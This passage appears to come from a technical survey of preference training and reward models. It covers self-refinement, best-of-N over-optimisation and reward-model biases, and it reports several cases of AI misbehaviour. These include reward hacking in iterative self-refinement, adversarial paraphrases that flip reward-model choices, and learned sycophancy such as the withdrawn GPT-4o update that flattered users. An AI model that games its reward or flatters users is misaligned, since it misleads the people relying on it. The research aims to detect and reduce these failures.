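The model trained on stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary pairs, so people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, running from 4 to 247 points, or preference rates of 51% to 81%. The judge model's comparisons show a larger and more certain advantage.

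The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The models trained on edits were first trained to imitate the final rewrites, then trained with a form of Anchored Preference Optimization, while the model trained on ordinary pairs used DPO without the imitation step. The researchers did use separate validation data to choose the best loss for each kind of pair. Imitation alone didn't affect quality, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

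Training the model to imitate the 277 rewrites did not improve its score, but training it on the same rewrites paired with the originals raised the score by more than 200 points. In this small experiment, nearly all the useful information was in the differences between the two versions.

Breaking the rewrite into steps mattered much less. Training only on pairs that ranked the final rewrite above the original worked almost as well as training on the full set of stepwise pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer could therefore ask for one complete revision instead of a series of steps. Marking passages also adds little annotation time. Marking passages and choosing between two answers took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone.

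Ordinary DPO can fail when the two answers in a pair are nearly identical. When the researchers used it on the stepwise edits, training could collapse and the model's output degenerated. They cite earlier work on the problem shown in the last row of the DPO table, where the winner's probability falls along with the loser's. Because the two versions share most of their words, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

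The method also assumes that every edit improves the answer, and no reward model or person checks this. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-edited answer may be worse than the original because its style or aims are no longer consistent. Accepting an edit only if a reward model scores it higher than the original by some margin would remove some of the pairs in which the edit is worse, but it would also bring back the reward model's errors.

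### Alternating training with self-refinement

A model that gets better at rewriting can produce better pairs for its next round of training. *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), later renamed EVOLVE, builds on this idea by training a model both to answer questions directly and to improve an answer it has already seen.

During fine-tuning, the model learns to write the winning answer both from the question alone and from the question together with the losing answer. Preference training then combines the DPO loss with a second loss for rewriting. The second loss compares the probabilities of the two answers when the model is given the losing answer, and it aims for a fixed gap between them rather than an ever-larger one.

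The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 existing preference pairs. The model then answered 5,000 new prompts and rewrote each answer three times. For each rewrite, its instructions let it either polish the previous version or start again. A reward model scored all four versions, and the researchers used the scores to make new training pairs. They then repeated the process with 10,000 more prompts.

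They compared EVOLVE with *iterative DPO*, which also alternates between generating pairs and training on them but doesn't train the model to rewrite. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted) and Arena Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, direct | Arena Hard, direct | AlpacaEval 2, after 3 rewrites | Arena Hard, after 3 rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 15.9 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
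| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 34.5 | 23.7 |
| EVOLVE, existing pairs only | 19.1 | 17.4 | 28.8 | 23.5 |
| EVOLVE, round 1 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 37.5 |
| EVOLVE, round 2 | 45.0 | 38.0 | 62.3 | 50.3 |

Rewriting lowered the Arena Hard scores of both models that weren't trained to do it, so learning to give better answers doesn't automatically teach a model to improve them. Zeng and colleagues emphasise the 62.3% score, which beat the 57.5% of GPT-4o, a much stronger model in general. But that result requires the model to write four answers in a row for every question, so it still needs extra computation each time the model is used. The direct scores show the gain from training without that computation, and on those EVOLVE beat iterative DPO by 10.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.4 on Arena Hard.

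Models trained on data from independent drafts did worse than those trained on data from successive rewrites. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly found that edited answers make better pairs than separate drafts.

The benefit of rewriting was much smaller on maths. Three rewrites raised the final model's accuracy from 71.9% to 73.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 48.7% to 50.1% on the harder MATH set. Zeng and colleagues attribute the small gains to a lack of maths-specific training. Another possible reason is that the rewrites mostly improved presentation. A judge model can reward better presentation on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard, but it doesn't affect whether a maths answer is correct.

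### OpenAI's goblins

A policy can learn an accidental habit from a reward as easily as an intended one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming.

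The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", included instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

The personality's instructions explained part of this. To find the rest, OpenAI compared answers produced during reinforcement learning for the same tasks, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes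 the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether people or a model produced the reward signal.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. A reward intended for one style can affect others, because the policy uses the same weights for all styles.

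The reward acted through reinforcement learning, so the case is only an analogy for best-of-N, but selection could amplify a habit in a similar way. Suppose 2% of drafts mention a goblin and the reward model always scores those drafts highest. Best-of-16 would then select a draft with a goblin 28% of the time. If the policy learned to imitate the selected answers exactly, a second round would raise the figure to 99%. A small bonus for goblins would also make them more common, but by much less.

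OpenAI describes a loop in which reusing model outputs as training data reinforces a tic. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the model produces it more often. Those answers then enter the data for later fine-tuning, which makes the tic more common still. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

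GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The loop could explain this increase, but OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the affected examples, so how much they contributed is unknown.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

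## Why a higher score can come with a worse answer

OpenAI's goblins were harmless, and users noticed them. But a reward model can also overrate answers that are wrong or unsafe. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more and more drafts can then make the chosen answers worse, which is called over-optimisation. Whether this happens depends on the kind of error in the score, as two invented reward models show.

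### A noisy score

Suppose the quality of a policy's drafts is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 16 drafts averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

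Quality and error vary equally, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winner's score is therefore about 1.25 quality and 1.25 error. Anyone looking only at the scores would think selection had helped twice as much as it did. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

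More drafts still improve the winning answer, even though half the apparent gain is always error. With 256 drafts, the winning score averages 4.0 and the winner's quality averages 2.0.

### A score with a blind spot

Now suppose the score equals the quality exactly for 99% of drafts. The other 1% are bad, with a quality of −2, but they have some feature that the reward model overrates so much that they outscore every ordinary draft. If even one of the N drafts is of this kind, it wins. The chance that none of them is equals 0.99^N, and in that case the winner really is the best draft. The winner's expected quality is therefore

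0.99^N × (expected quality of the best of N ordinary drafts) + (1 − 0.99^N) × (−2)

At N = 16, the chance of avoiding a bad draft is 85%. Ordinary drafts contribute 1.504 and bad ones subtract 0.297, leaving 1.21. At N = 64, ordinary drafts contribute 1.232 and bad ones subtract 0.949, leaving 0.28.

| N | Noisy score: winner's score | Noisy score: winner's quality | Blind spot: chance that a bad draft wins | Blind spot: winner's quality |
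| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 92% | −1.63 |

With the blind spot, quality peaks at 1.22 with 13 drafts. By about 80 drafts, selection is no better than sending the user a single draft.

Reward models are usually tested on how often they pick the better of two random drafts, but this accuracy is a poor guide to what happens when a developer selects from hundreds of drafts. The model with the blind spot scores 98% on this test, and the noisy model scores 75%. But few random pairs contain one of the bad drafts, whereas a set of 256 drafts nearly always does.

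With the noisy score, higher-scoring drafts are better on average at every level, including the top. With the blind spot, this holds for 99% of drafts but fails for the top 1%, and selection picks from that 1% more often as N grows. The average winning score keeps rising in both cases, so a developer who tracks only the score won't detect this failure.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse as their scores rose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in detail. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to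 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers using the smaller models' scores and checked how the gold model scored those answers.

For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, which the researchers calculated from N. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

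Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.0 at about N = 147, and returns to zero at about N = 24 million. If real reward models behave like this, best-of-N over-optimises much more gradually than in the invented blind-spot example. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

They also used a version of the noisy score to explain their curves. If noise were the only error, they argue, the gold score could only rise with the small model's score, but it fell, so there must be another cause. They think the main one is that strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its score is no longer a good guide. In their account, noise makes α smaller than the scores would suggest, and these unfamiliar answers are mostly responsible for β.

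Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using a larger policy didn't change much. The 6-billion-parameter policy's gold score started higher and so rose less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

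The experiment's biggest weakness is that the gold rater is itself a reward model. If it overrates something, the small models learn to overrate it too, and the result counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't capture the gap between a rater's labels and what people want. With human judges, the peak could well come earlier.

### Does quality have to fall?

Khalaf and colleagues study the same problem theoretically. They list four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the *hacking threshold*.

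In their abstract, they call the rise and fall "an inevitable property" of methods such as best-of-N, but their theorem is weaker. It rules out only curves that change direction more than once, so quality can keep rising, as it does with the noisy score.

Even this claim is too strong as stated, because it covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative. Suppose a draft is good if its score falls between the 60th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. A single draft is good 30% of the time. The highest-scoring draft is good 53% of the time with 4 drafts, 5% with 50 and 99% with 5,000, so the chance of a good answer rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds for best-of-N when quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, which is true of both invented reward models. That is a plausible assumption for many real ones, but developers would have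 to check it. A developer who finds a peak by testing a few values of N can't conclude from the theorem alone that there are no others.

### Newer reward models

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the 2022 experiment with larger models. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a gold rater with 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which the earlier work had not established.

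They begin with an upper limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some share p of those will suit a given prompt. Even a perfect ranking of them would only let a developer pick the best of about 2pM answers. The KL divergence K sets a second limit, because a policy that stays close to the original can't favour good answers very strongly. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain can't exceed

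σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

For best-of-N, K grows roughly as log N. To keep the two limits in balance, developers therefore have to increase N in proportion to M, so twice as many comparisons support about twice as many drafts. They can't get a starting number from the theory, because nobody knows p for real prompts.

In the experiments, the researchers increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tried up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. The peak gain grew linearly with √(log M), as the theory predicts, and √(log M) rises by only 40% when M grows 500-fold over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest model, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that extra comparisons bring diminishing gains. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.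 But Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the gold rater, and they say the result still has to be tested on human preferences.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided that problem in *From Curiosity to Caution* by using questions with definite answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 drafts for each question, and an older reward model called OASST chose one.

| Questions | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
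| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model ended up choosing a wrong answer more than 98% of the time. Correct drafts were available, since a different selection rule in the same experiment reached 22.1% accuracy at N = 512. On GSM8K, accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, released in 2025, so newer training data hasn't removed the problem, at least for small models.

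In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The correct difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. One draft set out its reasoning in numbered steps but took half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's, and answered 50. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 drafts, even though it also ignored the required answer format. The draft resembles the invented blind spot because it looks like careful work but contains a mistake that isn't reflected in the score.

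These figures measure correctness, so they don't show how quickly best-of-N would damage tone or helpfulness. Yu and colleagues also think the collapse on BigBench-Hard happened because the questions were much harder than those the reward model was trained on. There may never be such a mismatch when a reward model scores everyday advice, but the advice can still contain the same kind of mistake, such as a confident, well-organised answer that gives the wrong dose of tablets.

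### Rewriting with the same model as judge

Rewriting can over-optimise a score without hundreds of drafts. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one language model acted as both author and judge. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The judge graded each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall grade, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds of this produced six versions of each essay, including the original.

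The human graders all had a background in the humanities and used the same rubric as the judge. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series, so they couldn't reward an essay for having improved.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar grades. The judge's grades then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human grades fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of grades kept rising. The human graders found that depth, details and style either stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse in the last few rounds. This supports stopping after one rewrite, as CuratorKIT does.

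The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. There was a clear gap between the judge's grades and the human grades when both saw one round, and a larger gap when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more history than when both saw one round. But each arrangement had only 23 series of essays, so there may still be a gap that the test missed.

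When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded the essays one at a time, with no history, its grades stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge the essays reasonably well until it saw the conversation that had produced them. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge make the same misjudgements because they are the same model, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the conversation, the judge could also see its own earlier suggestions, and it may have given credit for following them whether or not they had helped.

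GPT-4's grades were also higher than the human grades, but by less, and the human grades rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old, so the gap may be much larger or smaller today. The comparison with a fresh judge is still useful because a developer can repeat it cheaply with any current model.

Requiring a rewrite to win by a margin doesn't solve this problem. The judge's grades rose because of the history it shared with the author, not because of small random errors, and a large enough rise will clear any fixed margin. Once the system accepts an overrated version, the next rewrite also has to beat it.

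### When a paraphrase reverses the preference

Style rewrites are supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning. They therefore depend on a reward model whose score changes with tone but not with the choice between two equally good words.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports how easily wording alone can change a reward model's choice. The researchers took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly. In each answer, they found the five words or parts of words that most affected the score and asked GPT-4o to reword those places without changing the meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the reward model preferred the worse answer.

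For the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the strongest reward models on a standard benchmark, this reversed 41% of the correct choices on a set of conversations about harmlessness and 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 38% and 64%.

These results come from a deliberate search for wording that fools the reward model, so an ordinary rewrite should reverse far fewer choices. The TruthfulQA figures are also less alarming than they look. The two Skywork models ranked only 28% of those pairs correctly before any rewording, which is worse than guessing, so many of their correct choices may have been lucky or made by a small margin, and therefore easy to reverse.

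The researchers also did not report asking people whether the rewording preserved the meaning. In one of their examples, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The better answer gently observes that the user seems to drink to calm down, and suggests breathing exercises. The reworded version gives the same advice, but it opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding". A rater might reasonably mark it down for this much breezier tone. The worse answer, which says it is glad that the user enjoys drinking, kept both its content and its cheerful tone when reworded. So some of the reversals may be fair judgements about style.

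That ambiguity is itself a problem for anyone judging a style rewrite by its score. Suppose a new version of draft B, the conditional advice about the missed tablet, scores 1 point higher than the original. The new version could be warmer, or it could contain words the reward model overrates, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Trying many rewrites makes the second explanation more likely. With the random scoring errors assumed earlier, a single rewrite that is only as good as the original clears the required margin of 1 about 8% of the time. The best of 16 such rewrites clears it just over 40% of the time. To get back to 8%, the developer would have to raise the margin to about 1.7, which would also reject many rewrites that really are better.

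## Which traits get over-rewarded, and what raters prefer

To find out which traits a reward model overrates, researchers change one trait of an answer, keep the rest as similar as they can and measure how the score changes. This doesn't show whether raters also favor that trait. If they don't, the reward model has learned their preferences incorrectly, and more comparisons may correct it. But more comparisons from the same raters will only reinforce a bias they share.

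Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Four are recent: three Skywork-Reward-V2 models (two with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion) and an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, from 2023, uses DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Most of the tests used questions with definite answers, so they measure whether a trait leads the reward model to a wrong answer, not whether raters would make the same mistake.

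### Length

For the length test, a Llama model attempted school maths problems many times each. For each problem, the researchers kept one correct and one wrong solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then had the model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct solution just as often when it is padded.

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct one when that one was padded. Several newer models, by contrast, were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

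The direction of the bias also depends on how it is measured. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set, one of the models that overcorrected still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27 between length and score (0 means no relation and 1 means the two orders match exactly). Long answers often contain more, so this correlation mixes length with quality. It also pools scores from different prompts, which aren't comparable.

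Raters somewhat prefer longer answers, but Stiennon and colleagues' reward model exaggerated that preference. The newer models' penalty for length is probably an error rather than a reflection of what raters prefer, at least in maths. A rater might well find padding tedious, but one who checked the working would be unlikely to choose a wrong solution because it was shorter.

### Subtracting a bias

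Fein and colleagues corrected the length bias without retraining the reward models. A reward model's last layer computes the score from a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. The researchers averaged these lists for padded solutions and subtracted the average for concise ones, which gave them a direction in the space of possible lists. They then removed the part of every list that lay along that direction.

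Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the score is half the first plus the second. Padded solutions average (3, 4) and score 5.5, while concise ones average (1, 4) and score 4.5. The difference is (2, 0), so the correction sets the first number to zero, and both kinds of solution score 4. If the second number represents correctness, the correction doesn't change it.

The researchers tested the correction on best-of-64 with new prompts. Among drafts for the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests and from 0.076 to 0.007 on maths. The accuracy of the winning maths draft rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias hadn't been lowering accuracy much there.

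Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers consider any loss under 5 points acceptable, which is lenient, since about 5 points separate the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

### Formatting and model style

A reward model ranked the maths draft with neat numbered steps first out of 1,000 even though its answer was wrong. This suggests that tidy formatting can hide a mistake, but one example can't show how much the numbering contributed. Fein and colleagues' tests of presentation cover the order of options and the style of particular language models, not bullet points or bold type.

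One experiment tested the effect of order by moving the correct answer between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions, and between first and last in a sentence listing the options. All five reward models favoured some positions, with differences of 2% to 28%. Subtracting a direction for position reduced the variation in three of them.

For style, they compared the probabilities that ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families assigned to each answer, then checked whether answers that resembled one model's writing scored higher or lower. Across 4,800 answers, the average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. Squaring these correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in rank on average, and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

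Some of this could be deserved, because if a language model tends to write good answers, answers that resemble its own should score higher. Raters may also have the same tastes, and the correlations can't separate these explanations. Fein and colleagues place style among the biases that subtracting one direction can't fix, because style is mixed up with content and changes from prompt to prompt.

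### Expressed confidence

A wrong answer that admits doubt is useful because it warns the user to check. Fein and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last.

They tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five models preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

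Subtracting a direction for hedging reduced the bias against hedged answers in every model. Afterwards, the models still scored plain answers higher on questions they could rank correctly without any hedges, but they scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. So the reward models contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had masked.

In a second test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether its chosen answer was correct. For one of the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. But full correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the other, and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the Allen Institute's model. Removing only half of the direction avoided that loss, so developers have to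 tune the strength for each reward model.

None of this shows whether raters dislike doubt as much. A rater who can't check an answer might reasonably take hesitation as a sign that it's wrong. Raters could also easily dislike an empty hedge like "I'm not entirely sure" but appreciate draft B's condition about the missed tablet, which tells the user that the advice depends on the drug.

### Sycophancy in reward models

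Sycophancy is harder to measure because agreeing with the user is often correct. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model chose the correct answer when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user that was either correct or incorrect. An ideal reward model would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
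| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama, 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Even the best of these models abandoned a correct answer almost a quarter of the time because the user had suggested a different one. The Allen Institute's model, otherwise a strong reward model, did so more than half the time.

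Subtracting a direction for agreement couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse. In the two-number example, it is as if agreement and correctness shared the first number, so setting it to zero removed both.

### Where the bias comes from

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether raters were responsible for sycophancy. They studied HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' comparisons of AI answers that Anthropic published in 2022. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression on those labels correctly predicted raters' choices in new pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

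Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of a win. Truthfulness also helped, but no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then selected drafts with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It had learned helpfulness from people's judgements and harmlessness from an AI system's. As the number of drafts to choose from rose to 32, the winning drafts became less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A reward model that simply favoured sycophancy would have made them more sycophantic.

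The selected drafts would have improved further with better scoring. Adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers, led the same reward model to select less sycophantic drafts. Reinforcement learning had a different effect from selection. During Claude 2's training, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise arguments that users said they liked.

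To compare the reward model with people, the researchers used 266 common misconceptions. A language model wrote replies that agreed with each one, and the researchers kept the reply, out of 4,096 attempts, that another reward model scored as most persuasive. The Claude 2 reward model preferred these replies to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

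Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the people who held the misconception. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Raters therefore share some of the bias, although in this test they may have chosen the sycophantic reply because it was well argued, not because they liked being agreed with.

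### How a bias in comparisons can grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias among raters can become a larger one in the policy. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. The argument has three steps:

1. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, take the probability p that raters prefer the agreeing one, and convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry rule, this is the score gap between the two answers.
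2. Average the log-odds over all such pairs. If the average is positive, a reward model that fits the raters perfectly gives agreeing answers a higher average score.
3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy agrees with false beliefs more often than before.

Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without meeting the condition in step 2. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is −0.09. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall but have the lower average score.

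Step 3 holds exactly only when training pressure is weak. Under stronger pressure, the highest scores matter more than the average. In the same example, suppose the policy agrees half the time before training and every correction has the same score. With the KL penalty β set to 1, the best policy agrees 57% of the time, even though corrections score higher on average.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so in this example it increases agreement even faster. When one of two drafts agrees with the user and the other corrects them, the agreeing draft wins nine times out of ten, so best-of-2 returns an agreeing answer 70% of the time. A developer who measures only the average score gap could wrongly conclude that selection is safe.

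The size of the effect also depends on how often the policy already agrees with false beliefs. If it almost never does, training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested the argument on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selected more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic ones on the rest. The overall effect on users therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may be why Sharma and colleagues found that selection helped in some tests.

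The researchers also conjecture that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. They don't test this.

### What raters chose in three datasets

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found only weak support in three datasets for a common explanation of sycophancy, that raters generally prefer to be agreed with. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which aimed to capture diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers.

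A language model graded each answer to a user's claim on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the claim was valid. On 299 test answers, it matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time on whether the answer agreed inappropriately with the user.

The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

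| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference involved valid claims, where agreeing is usually right.

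The last row is more worrying because the agreeable answer had a large advantage (+23.4) when Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as a bad justification for how they had treated someone. Community Alignment shows no such advantage (−2.3). The study included any category with more than 100 comparisons. If these two had only slightly more, their margins of error would be 10 points or more, which is too wide to distinguish −2.3 from zero but would not explain +23.4.

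The Arena result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since people there vote on answers to their own questions, and an outsider has less reason to want the user to be in the right. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the instructions to raters, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. The figures also don't control for other qualities, so an agreeable answer might win because it's clearer. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to try to separate such traits.

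Even a preference for agreeing with valid claims can cause problems. If most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a reward model to test it. It would fit the linear correction's failure to separate bad agreement from good.

### The GPT-4o update

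In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

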